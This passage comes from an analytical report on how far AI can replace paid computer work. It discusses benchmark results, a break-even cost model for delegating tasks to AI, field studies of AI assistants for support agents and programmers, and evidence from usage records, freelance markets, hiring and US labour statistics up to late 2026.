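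Mollick (2026) takes a similar view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 almost qualifies. But he says this definition excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. He also finds that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or made-up facts and are harder to describe. If so, they will also be harder for a checker to catch.

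Brand and Burnham expected that even an AI with very high scores on benchmarks such as APEX-Agents and GDPval would be a better assistant, not a replacement for whole jobs. They thought people would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already did.

The weakest-part argument explains only why a company still needs some of its workers, not all of them. If AI takes over three quarters of each analyst's work on a team of ten, three analysts could do the rest, unless the company wants more analysis than before.

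For the AI of late 2026, the second reading seems closer to the truth. The failures at Epoch involved judgment about what a result means and what to leave out, and the rest of the work isn't usable without that judgment. Whether this reading will still be closer in a year or two is much less clear, and depends on whether the same parts keep failing as the models improve. Researchers could find out by tracking the parts separately. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* begins this for AI research by listing more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. AI is closing the gaps if the lowest ratings rise as fast as the average, but a handful of tasks that stay at 0 or 1 while the rest reach 5 would limit how soon AI can do the whole job.

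### Would a median employee pass?

These results reveal little about how AI compares with typical workers until someone measures how those workers would score. They would certainly score below 100%. An employee who met each requirement 97% of the time, independently, would meet all of them 89% of the time on a list of four, as in APEX-Agents, 54% of the time on a list of twenty, and about 1% of the time on BankerToolBench's list of 150.

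The graders' errors would also lower human workers' scores. Bankers who graded the same requirements agreed 84.6% of the time. This implies, by the same calculation as for GDPval's graders, that each gets about 8% of the verdicts wrong. Flawless work would then score about 92%.

At Epoch, "rejected or revised" is a demanding definition of failure. Editors and managers revise most people's first drafts, including good ones, and a new employee allowed one attempt and no questions would have many drafts sent back. Epoch is also a research organisation with high standards, which a typical data analyst or designer from elsewhere might not meet even on a third attempt. An AI could therefore fail all eleven tasks and still be as good as the median worker in some of these occupations.

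The BankerToolBench result is harder to dismiss. A junior banker whose work needed more than light edits five times out of six would probably soon lose the job, as would a consultant or lawyer who missed something essential in 70% of short assignments. On those tasks, the models of early 2026 were very likely worse than the median person in the job. The newest models haven't closed the gap at Epoch, but it's unclear how they compare with a median employee.

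Epoch could compare the AI with people on its own work quite cheaply. It could give the eleven tasks to five recent hires from ordinary employers, each working only in their own field and under the same rules as the AI, and have staff grade all the results without knowing who produced them. Epoch would then learn how often people pass on the first attempt and whether they fail in the same ways as the AI, in particular how often they mistake a fault in their own experiment for a discovery.

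Employers use probation periods to test whether new employees are reliable over months. In an equivalent test for AI, an agent and a new employee would work under the same manager for three months. Both could ask questions, and the test would measure how often the manager had to step in for each.

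## When delegating to AI costs less than doing the work

Delegating to AI can save an employer money even if the AI fails at most tasks, as long as attempts are cheap and someone can quickly spot the bad ones. If checking the work costs nearly as much as doing it, the employer can lose money even with an AI that usually succeeds.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an employer lets the AI try every task first. Each attempt costs *m* in model use, and a person then reviews the result at a cost of *r*. With probability *p* the result is good enough to use. Otherwise a person does the task from scratch, at the usual cost *h*. The employer pays for the model and the review every time, but for the human work only after a failure:

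Expected cost = *m* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*h*

Without the AI, the task costs *h*. Delegating is cheaper if *m* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*h* is less than *h*, which simplifies to:

*p* > (*m* + *r*) / *h*

If an expert costs $60 an hour and needs seven hours for a task, the task costs $420. If the AI uses $5 of computing and the expert spends an hour reviewing its work, delegating breaks even at a success rate of 65/420, or 15.5%. If a worker costs $25 an hour and needs eight hours, the task costs $200. With the same $5 of computing and a supervisor doing the same $60 review, the break-even rate is 65/200, or 32.5%.

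| AI's success rate | Expected cost of the expert's task (normally $420) | Expected cost of the lower-paid worker's task (normally $200) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $401 | $225 |
| 30% | $359 | $205 |
| 50% | $275 | $165 |
| 90% | $107 | $85 |

An AI that fails four out of five of the expert's tasks still saves $19 per task, but it would lose $25 per task on the lower-paid worker's tasks.

So an AI that matches the median worker can still cost more. If a clerk does a task in an hour for $25 and the AI's version needs a $60 review, delegating loses money even if the AI is always right. This can easily happen when an employer trusts an experienced clerk to work unchecked but doesn't trust the AI. If the supervisor would review human work just as carefully, the human version of the $200 task costs $260, and the break-even rate falls to 25%.

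The rule understates how much AI can save in one respect, because it assigns no value to a failed attempt. If a rejected draft still halved the work on the $200 task, the total cost would be $165 even if no draft ever passed. AI would then be assisting the worker rather than replacing them, but it would still save money.

An employer who knows which tasks the AI does well can also save money by delegating only those, even if the AI's average success rate is too low to justify delegating everything. Suppose the AI succeeds at 60% of one kind of $200 task and 0% of another, and the two are equally common. On average, delegating both kinds loses $5 per task, while delegating only the first kind saves $55 per delegated task.

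### Errors that get past the reviewer

Reviewers miss things. Let *u* be the share of failures the reviewer misses, and *L* the loss from each missed failure. The expected cost becomes:

Expected cost = *m* + *r* + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *u*)*h* + *uL*]

When mistakes are expensive, the quality of the review can matter more than the price of the model. Suppose the reviewer misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs the employer $5,000, perhaps because a client gets a wrong price. The break-even success rate then rises from 15.5% to about 60% for the expert's task, and from 32.5% to about 80% for the lower-paid worker's task.

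People make expensive mistakes too, so a calculation that counts only the AI's mistakes is biased against the AI. If the expert, working unchecked, made a $5,000 mistake on 5% of tasks, the task would cost $670 on average, and the AI's break-even rate would be about 45%.

As the AI improves, the employer may be better off not reviewing some of its work. If the AI succeeds at the $200 task 95% of the time, a $60 review that catches every error is worth paying for only when an undetected error would cost more than $1,400. An error in a tax return might cost that much, but one in a routine internal summary probably wouldn't.

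### GDPval's time and cost figures

Patwardhan and colleagues use the same formula to estimate savings on GDPval's 220 public tasks. A professional takes an average of 404 minutes per task, which costs $361 at median wages. Reviewing the AI's version takes 109 minutes and costs $86. They count the AI as successful when its work beat the professional's.

The table compares three ways of using the AI. In the first, nobody reviews its work. In the second, a professional reviews one attempt and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. In the third, the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one passes. Each cell shows how many times faster the work gets done, then how many times cheaper. A number below 1 means that using the AI is slower or more expensive than not using it.

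| Model | Win rate | No review | One try, with review | Repeated tries, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 / 5,172 | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.46 / 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 / 1,265 | 1.02 / 1.06 | 1.06 / 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 / 480 | 1.08 / 1.13 | 1.28 / 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 / 474 | 1.12 / 1.18 | 1.39 / 1.63 |

With one reviewed try, GPT-5's 474-fold cost advantage shrinks to a saving of about 15%. Nearly all of the remaining cost is human time.

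The break-even rate for cost on these tasks is about 24%, because the review costs $86 and the task costs $361. GPT-4o is below that rate and loses money, while o4-mini is just above it and saves a little. Repeated tries don't change the break-even rate, but they make the gain or loss larger.

The figures for repeated tries assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. But an AI that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, as the repeated runs on APEX-Agents showed. Patwardhan and colleagues point out a bias in the opposite direction, because a professional would improve the request after each failure and get quicker at reviewing.

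Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models could complete the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts, but added that this left out the human effort needed in a real workplace. OpenAI had included the same caveat, in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI’s GDPval LLM benchmark*. It wrote that the numbers "reflect pure model inference time and API billing rates", meaning the time the model runs and the price OpenAI charges for it.

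OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.2 worked more than 11 times as fast as experts at less than 1% of the cost, and won or tied 70.9% of comparisons. If 70.9% is the success rate and review takes as long as in the original study, having the model try once and reviewing the result makes the work about 1.5 times as fast and cuts its cost by a little under half. That is a large saving for an office, but much smaller than OpenAI's speed and cost figures imply.

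These estimates depend on what counts as success. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that GPT-5 scored 38.8% on the measure on which GPT-5.2 scored 70.9%, so the 39.0% in the table may already include ties. Either way, it excludes usable work that lost to an expert's. The severity ratings of GPT-5's losses suggest that around 82% of its deliverables were fit for use. For an employer who needs only adequate work, and so can use 82% as the success rate, one reviewed try with GPT-5 would be about 2.4 times cheaper than a professional, instead of 1.18 times.

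But reviewing every result limits the savings. Even a free, instant and flawless AI would make these tasks only 3.7 times faster and 4.2 times cheaper, because the review takes 109 minutes. Saving more would require faster reviews or leaving some results unreviewed. Ordinary reviews may take less than 109 minutes, since that figure comes from graders comparing the AI's work with a human's, but a reviewer who is personally liable for mistakes may need longer.

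Patwardhan and colleagues don't include the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Trying GPT-5 once and reviewing the result saves about $54 per task. If just under 2% of its deliverables would be catastrophic and the reviewer caught none of them, the saving would disappear once the average catastrophe cost about $3,000. If the reviewer caught nine in ten, that threshold would rise to about $30,000. A wrong diagnosis could cost that much, but a rude email to a customer probably wouldn't.

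Using a model isn't always this cheap. On the Remote Labor Index, running an agent may cost $50 to $150 per project, while the median project cost $200 when a human professional did it.

### Customer support: the weakest workers gained most

In the break-even rule, a reviewer accepts or rejects finished work. But in many jobs people use AI while they work, so researchers measure how much workers produce with and without it.

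*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) is the best-known study of this kind, though the technology it studied is now outdated. It followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant mostly between autumn 2020 and winter 2021. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses in chats of about 40 minutes. The assistant, built on an early GPT model, suggested replies and linked to technical documents. The agents could ignore it, and on average they followed 38% of its suggestions.

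The company gave agents access at different times, so the study could compare those who had the assistant with those still waiting. Managers chose who went first, which makes the comparison weaker than one based on random assignment, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour, and the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more. The most skilled fifth didn't get more productive, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

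New agents also improved faster with the assistant. Those with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. Agents still did better than before when the software was down, so some of the improvement was learning.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, randomised experiment, also with an older model. In January and February 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 support agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year. On average, the assistant shortened chats by 1.1% and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Customers came back with the same problem as often as before, perhaps because the assistant gave agents no new powers to issue refunds or make exceptions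 to the rules.

The effects varied widely among agents. Ratings rose by an estimated 0.81 points for the fifth of agents who had been rated lowest, and fell by 0.28 points for the fifth who had been rated highest. Customers of the top group also came back slightly more often, and the agents in that group spent more time away in other chats and answered more slowly. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the way these agents worked.

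Some of this may be regression to the mean. Agents ranked low because of one bad month will usually do better the next month, and those ranked high because of a good month will usually do worse. The average rating of the weakest agents with the assistant rose from 2.18 to 2.98. That rise is almost identical to the estimated effect, which can be right only if these agents would have barely improved without the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for regression to the mean in their own data and found little sign of it.

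### What a narrower gap shows about the AI

A simple model explains why weak workers gain most from AI. If every worker uses the better of their own answer and the AI's, those who are worse than the AI rise to its level. The gains shrink as workers' skill approaches the AI's, and workers at or above that level gain nothing.

On this model, the assistant from 2020 gave better advice than a novice would, but no better than the best fifth of agents would. That fits how its developers trained it, on past chats with those from top performers marked, so its advice to the best agents mostly repeated methods they already used.

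An AI that was better than everyone would also narrow the gap between workers, because they would all end up at its level, but even the best workers would gain. A narrower gap alone is therefore weak evidence of how good an AI is, and the results for the best workers are stronger evidence.

Even those results need careful interpretation. The best workers may gain little because they seldom use the tool. At Alibaba, the top fifth of agents used it in 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the bottom fifth. The tool can also distract top workers and make their work worse. Among the Alibaba agents who had the assistant, the gap in ratings between the top and bottom fifths shrank by almost one point, and about a sixth of that came from the top group's ratings falling. These top agents were the best of a group with about four months' experience on average, so they were far from domain experts.

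These experiments also can't show whether the AI could do the job alone. The support agents rejected most of its suggestions, and the assistant in the American study made none when it had too little data on a problem. A novice who can look up customer records and ignore bad suggestions may do well with an AI that would do badly alone. A support agent who ignores good advice can also make the AI look less capable than it is.

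### Experienced programmers

METR's study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 programmers at the top of their field, who had worked on their own large software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks that took about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old models.

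The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of nearly 40%.

The break-even rule helps explain this. These programmers knew their code so well that they could do a task themselves quickly, so *h* was low. The AI's success rate was also low, since they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it wrote. They were free not to use AI on any task, so programmers who could tell when delegating would save time should not have lost much. But they misjudged this and didn't notice, which is a reason to distrust estimates of AI's savings that managers and workers make from memory.

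A second trial began in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the 95% intervals run from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning programmers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones.

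METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the study was missing people and tasks that would have shown them. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One programmer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

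*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis, estimates a 20% speedup once the missing tasks and programmers are included. Its assumptions were chosen to favour large effects, and its author doesn't offer the figure as a best guess. So by late 2025 AI had probably begun to help even experts on code they knew well, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the models have improved a great deal since then.

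### Time saved and value gained

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

Both figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and people who benefit a lot from AI were probably more likely to answer. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

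AI can speed up work by more than it increases the value of what people produce, because people start using it for tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time to build by hand but isn't very important to the project.

The break-even rule doesn't apply here, because nobody would do the task without AI. The relevant comparison is between the cost of trying and the value of the result, *v*. If the researcher gives up when the AI fails, trying is worthwhile when *pv* is greater than *m* + *r*. Suppose the dashboard is worth $100, would cost $420 to make by hand, and costs $65 to try with an AI that succeeds 80% of the time. Each try is worth $80 on average, for a gain of $15. A measure based on time saved would value each success at $420 instead of $100.

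## How much work has been replaced: usage, hiring and freelance markets

If AI can already do a large share of paid computer work, some of that work should have moved from people to AI. AI companies' usage records are the evidence closest to the tasks themselves. Freelance markets show what clients still pay people for, job postings show which workers firms plan to hire, and national statistics show total employment and wages.

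| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Which tasks people hand to AI, and how completely | Whether anyone would otherwise have been paid to do them |
| Freelance markets | Whether clients buy less of a kind of work | Work done inside firms |
| Job postings and hiring | Whether firms add fewer people | The reason, and what happens to current staff |
| Employment and wages | Whether workers as a whole have lost jobs or pay | Small effects, and losses that growth elsewhere offsets |

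### What people hand over to AI

An Anthropic study of two million Claude conversations from November 2025 found that 49% of jobs could use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, according to Euronews (2026). This figure measures how widely AI could be used across jobs, and a task can appear in the conversations even if most people paid to do it still work without AI.

In 52% of that month's conversations, people worked with Claude rather than delegating the task, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*, so at most 48% were delegation. Companies seem to delegate more. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) reported that three-quarters of companies working with Claude used it for "full task delegation". But a company that delegates one routine report counts the same in that figure as one that delegates most of a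 department's work.

The *Economic Index June 2026 report*, the latest edition of Anthropic's study, rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5 but gives no overall share of delegated work. The average rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's general-purpose products, chat and Cowork. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of output. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that does so has a single human instruction. Some of the gap remains when both products run the same model, so how much people delegate depends on habit and product design as well as on what the AI can do.

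Even full delegation in this sense isn't always replacement. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an order and takes the result, but also if the user keeps steering the work by asking for changes, such as making an email more casual. Users also stay more involved in higher-paid work. In conversations about the tasks of the best-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in those of the worst-paid third, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns.

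Anthropic also surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 answers to usage records. Over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks entirely on its own within a year. The respondents aren't typical workers. Around 30% have computer or mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% are women. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks that AI can do today about ten percentage points lower than beginners did. They often thought AI lacked the judgment or knowledge of context that their work requires.

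In the survey, 27% of respondents said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. This answer comes closer to measuring replacement than the others do, because sellers of those services have presumably lost some income, although the survey did not measure how much.

OpenAI's comparable figures measure what people ask for, not how much they delegate. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI finding that 43.5% of work-related ChatGPT messages tied to a particular occupation's tasks involve a task that traditionally belongs to an occupation other than the user's own. A shop owner who has ChatGPT draft a contract may have replaced an hour of a lawyer's time. But many shop owners would otherwise have copied an old contract or done without one, and in those cases AI has added work without taking any from a lawyer.

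### What freelance clients stopped buying

Freelance markets can show whether such savings affect the people who used to do the work. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer* describes Upwork as a spot market for short, usually remote projects. A client there who no longer needs a translator can stop ordering translations, while an employer has to dismiss the translator or wait for them to leave.

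SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes how Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA studied 49,610 Upwork freelancers, who completed about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang scored each category of work by the share of its tasks that a language model could speed up by at least half. Translation scored highest, and photography was near the bottom. They compared how exposed and unexposed categories changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7%.

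The share of work lost to AI could be larger or smaller than the 7% fall. The comparison with less exposed categories would understate the loss if AI also took work from those categories, as image generators may have done with photography. It could overstate the loss if clients cut back on writing and translation for other reasons. Still, a 7% fall is small for categories in which a language model could speed up most of the tasks.

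Siddiq and Zhang also measured what predicts who gets hired, using Shapley values, which divide credit among predictors. In a hypothetical example, client ratings alone explain 30% of the differences in how many contracts freelancers win, price alone explains 20%, and the two together explain 40%. Ratings add 30 percentage points if they enter the calculation first and 20 if they enter second, so their Shapley value is the average, 25. The same method gives price 15.

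In the most exposed categories, freelancers' self-descriptions, credentials and reputations together became about 7.8% less predictive of who was hired after ChatGPT's release, while price became 1.1% more predictive. Both changes were larger in the final year of the data, at about 10.1% and 1.8%. From mid-2025 to early 2026, cheaper freelancers in these categories won 7.9% more contracts than earlier trends predicted. UCLA Anderson Review concludes that clients are choosing more by price and less by experience.

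This is consistent with AI raising weaker freelancers towards the level of stronger ones, as it did for customer-support agents. If so, much of the change is assistance, because clients still hire a person. SmarterArticles overstates the change by calling expertise a commodity, since the signals of skill kept about nine tenths of their predictive power.

Clients may also have stopped trusting some of those signals. Galdin and Silbert (2025) study how language models make written applications less useful as a signal to employers. When anyone can produce a polished, tailored proposal, clients learn less about a freelancer from a good one. That could explain why self-descriptions lost predictive power, but it doesn't easily explain why reputation lost about as much, since freelancers can't use ChatGPT to improve their client ratings in the same way.

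Chin and colleagues' study, published in November 2026, covers the same market from the clients' side. Staff of OpenAI and Upwork wrote it, and both companies have a stake in the results. OpenAI sells a product that people accuse of destroying jobs, and Upwork makes money when clients keep hiring. The study presents its results as descriptive and doesn't claim to measure what AI caused.

In 43 of the 63 categories of work compared, the pattern fits substitution, because the category either was relatively common on ChatGPT and lost share on Upwork, or was relatively rare on ChatGPT and gained share. The other 20 showed the opposite pattern. Content writing had the clearest loss. It made up 14.5% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations, and its share of Upwork postings fell roughly 31% in a year, from about 1.8% to 1.3% in the first half of 2026. The share of postings rose about 16% for video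 and animation and about 41% for mobile development.

| Kind of work | Share of Upwork postings, first half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% |
| Data entry and transcription | 1.39% | 1.09% |
| Customer service and tech support | 1.12% | 1.23% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% |
| Mobile development | 5.54% | 7.81% |

Customer service is one of the exceptions, since it gained share on Upwork although it is much more common on ChatGPT.

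Because these are shares of a total, the kinds of freelance work that shrank least would gain share even if AI cut every kind. Chin and colleagues say that content-writing postings fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025, so the total was falling too. They don't give the total or explain why it fell. The study is decent evidence that demand is moving away from the work people most often do with ChatGPT, but it provides very little evidence of how much freelance work AI has replaced overall.

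*From Producing to Validating* (2026) summarises earlier studies with similar findings. In those studies, demand for freelancers fell most in coding, writing and image creation. Freelancers in occupations more exposed to AI lost contracts and earnings, and top-rated freelancers fared no better than the rest.

### What employers say about their own hiring

Most computer work happens inside firms, where the first sign of replacement is likely to be fewer advertised jobs. *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews that Anthropic's economists conducted at 58 firms that use Claude. Two thirds of the firms said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two firms described someone losing a job because the position had been eliminated (Neely, 2026, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*). Most of the reductions were new positions that growing firms no longer expected to need.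 About a third were existing positions that firms left empty after someone resigned.

Some of these cases are close to outright replacement. One firm introduced an agent that checks documents against its approval rules and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Nine of the 58 had cut back on outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu in *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). But among the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% increased what the firm produced and only 19% cut costs. All of these firms are Anthropic's customers, so they wouldn't include firms that tried Claude and gave up on it.

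Anthropic's own report, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), says that the company hires a smaller share of junior technical staff than before. The share fell from nearly 30% to 9% after March 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives for publishing the report, because the company might soon sell shares to the public and benefits if investors believe its agents can do employees' work.

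The share is also a poor measure of replacement in a growing company. If Anthropic's total hiring rose to more than 3.3 times its earlier level, it would have hired more juniors than before, even at a 9% share.

Large companies in other industries make bolder claims. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Amazon, Salesforce, Allianz and HP have cited AI as a reason for job cuts, and that JPMorgan Chase said AI had let it reduce staffing in some departments by 30% to 40%. Some of these claims may be true, but investors would surely rather hear that a company is cutting jobs because of AI than because sales are weak.

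### Job postings and the stock market

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) looks for a link between how exposed a company is to AI agents and how many jobs it advertises, rather than relying on what companies say. The sample covers 1,784 listed US companies and 34.8 million job postings.

They infer each company's exposure from its share price. First they measure agent use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. A model's response counts as agent use if it ends by calling a tool, for example to run code or open a file. Then, for each company, they fit this equation to 26 weeks of data:

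Share return = *a* + *β* × growth in agent use + *γ* × market return + everything else

*β* is the company's exposure. It is high if the company's shares tend to do well in weeks when agent use grows fast, after allowing for the market as a whole. The measure assumes that investors collectively know which companies agents will affect, and that their trades reveal it. It is at least slightly predictive. Companies one standard deviation more exposed were 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings over the next six months, when the average was 5.5%.

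Companies with one standard deviation more exposure then had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine, after controlling for industry, size, recent performance and other characteristics.

Borri and colleagues also studied what happened after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 on September 29, 2025. From January 2024 until the release, growth in job postings did not clearly differ between companies with high and low exposure in any month. In the six months after the release, a company one standard deviation more exposed had 4.73% lower growth. Controlling for exposure to AI in general lowers the figure to 4.15%, or about 82 fewer postings for a company that would otherwise have published 2,006.

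With the same control, the fall was 4.54% for non-senior jobs. For senior jobs it was close to zero and not statistically significant. Jobs requiring less than six years' experience fell by 4.87%, while those requiring more didn't change significantly. Advertised wages didn't fall.

One risk of inferring exposure from share prices is that the *β* of any single company is mostly noise. Suppose a company's shares move by 5% in a typical week for reasons unrelated to AI or the market. With only 26 weeks of data, chance alone would shift the measured effect of a strong week for agent use by about one percentage point (5% divided by the square root of 26). The average effect for health companies, the most negative of any industry, was only −0.47 points. Such random noise normally makes a real relationship look weaker, though, so it can't easily explain the result.

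Coincidence is a bigger threat, because every company's *β* in the event study comes from the same weeks. Suppose agent use grew fastest in weeks when investors expected interest rates to fall. Companies with a lot of debt would then seem exposed to agents, and if rates later stayed high, they would hire less for reasons unrelated to AI. The controls reduce this risk but can't remove it. Borri and colleagues designed the event study to address their concern that investors may react to growth prospects or staff cuts they see coming, which would affect both the share price and later job postings.

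A company's high *β* is also ambiguous, because investors might expect the company to save on staff or to sell more to AI companies. A company threatened by agents would have a low *β*, but it might also hire less. The largest estimated fall in postings by industry is 7.50% over six months, in health, where most people wouldn't first look for the effects of AI agents.

The result is still worth taking seriously, but the effect on jobs is smaller than the effect on postings. Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff, of whom 150 leave every year. If it needs 5% fewer people, it can hire 100 replacements instead of 150, which cuts hiring by a third without anyone losing their job. By the same arithmetic, 2.11% fewer hires would leave that firm with about 0.3% fewer staff after a year. The comparison is also between companies, so it can't show whether people whom the exposed companies didn't hire found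 similar jobs elsewhere.

### Young workers

"Canaries in the Coal Mine", by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, is the best-known study of AI and young workers. It uses payroll records, which track jobs rather than job advertisements. Its first version, from August 2025, estimated that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. Borri and colleagues report that the 2026 version still finds weaker employment growth among these young workers, mostly because firms hire fewer of them.

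Anthropic found something similar in another dataset. People Matters reports that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 find jobs in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 14% since 2022. The researchers called the evidence tentative, because some may have chosen other careers or gone back to education. Unemployment rates had remained broadly similar among more and less exposed workers.

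Replacement could plausibly start with young workers, because juniors do more of the well-specified work that AI handles best, and a firm can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. But juniors also suffer first when firms cut hiring for any other reason, and there were other reasons. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic. The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, which made growth more expensive to finance. These companies had hired many software developers, who are also among the workers most exposed to AI.

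Brynjolfsson and colleagues try to rule out interest rates and pandemic overhiring as explanations by comparing occupations within the same firm, since high interest rates should affect the whole firm. The comparison removes much of their effect, but a firm that hired too many programmers and too few accountants in 2021 would still cut back mainly on programmers. Interest rates and the pandemic explain less of what Borri and colleagues found, because the gap between companies in their study opened only in late 2025.

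Another possibility is that firms hire less to pay for AI, in which case people would lose jobs without AI doing their work. Borri and colleagues' data don't support this for agents. Companies with more exposure to AI in general increased their investment faster, but exposure to agents made no significant difference to investment growth.

The effect of employers' expectations on hiring is harder to separate from the effect of replacement. Hiring a new graduate may take a year or two to pay off. A manager who expects AI to do the graduate's work by then might not hire anyone, even if today's AI can't do that work.

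### Employment and wages in the whole economy

The newest official US figures show no sign of mass replacement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on December 4, reports that employers' payrolls fell by 6,000 people in November, which is practically no change. Over the previous 12 months, employers had added an average of 67,000 people a month. Employment changed little in information and in professional and business services, two industries with a lot of computer work. In financial activities, it was 129,000 below its May 2025 peak.

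Unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Among people over 25 with at least a bachelor's degree, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. The overall rate fell mainly because fewer people were looking for work, so the drop isn't clearly good news for office workers. In the survey of households, the number of unemployed people fell by 913,000 over the year, and the number of people with jobs fell by 123,000. Average hourly pay rose by 3.0%.

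CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) says that forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and suggests that high interest rates and inflation may be making employers more cautious.

A modest amount of replacement could easily go unnoticed in national totals. Suppose 60 million Americans work mainly at a computer, and AI took over the jobs of 1% of them, or 600,000 people. If they all stayed unemployed and kept looking for work, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.35 percentage points, which is less than it fell over the past year for other reasons. If half of them found new jobs, the rise would be about as large as an ordinary fluctuation over a month or two. But if AI had already taken over a third of computer jobs and left those people unemployed, the unemployment rate would be about 16%.

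Data on individual workers can reveal smaller effects. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official registers of pay and hours. In 2025 they reported that chatbots had had no measurable effect on either, and they could rule out all but very small average effects. This study and the payroll study could both be right, because an average over all workers in an occupation moves little if the only people affected are juniors whom firms didn't hire. The two studies also cover different countries, Denmark and the United States, and the Danish one covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, before agents were in wide use.

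Wages may respond more slowly than hiring, because employers rarely cut the pay of people they already employ. According to an analysis of over a billion job advertisements by the consulting firm PwC, cited by SmarterArticles, advertised salaries have risen 37% since 2021 in jobs where AI takes over mostly routine work, compared with 26% in jobs where it takes over expert tasks, such as software development. This fits the Upwork finding that skill is losing some of its value where AI can supply it. But the comparison starts before ChatGPT existed, and it depends on how PwC sorted jobs into the two groups.

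### Why ability doesn't turn into replacement at once

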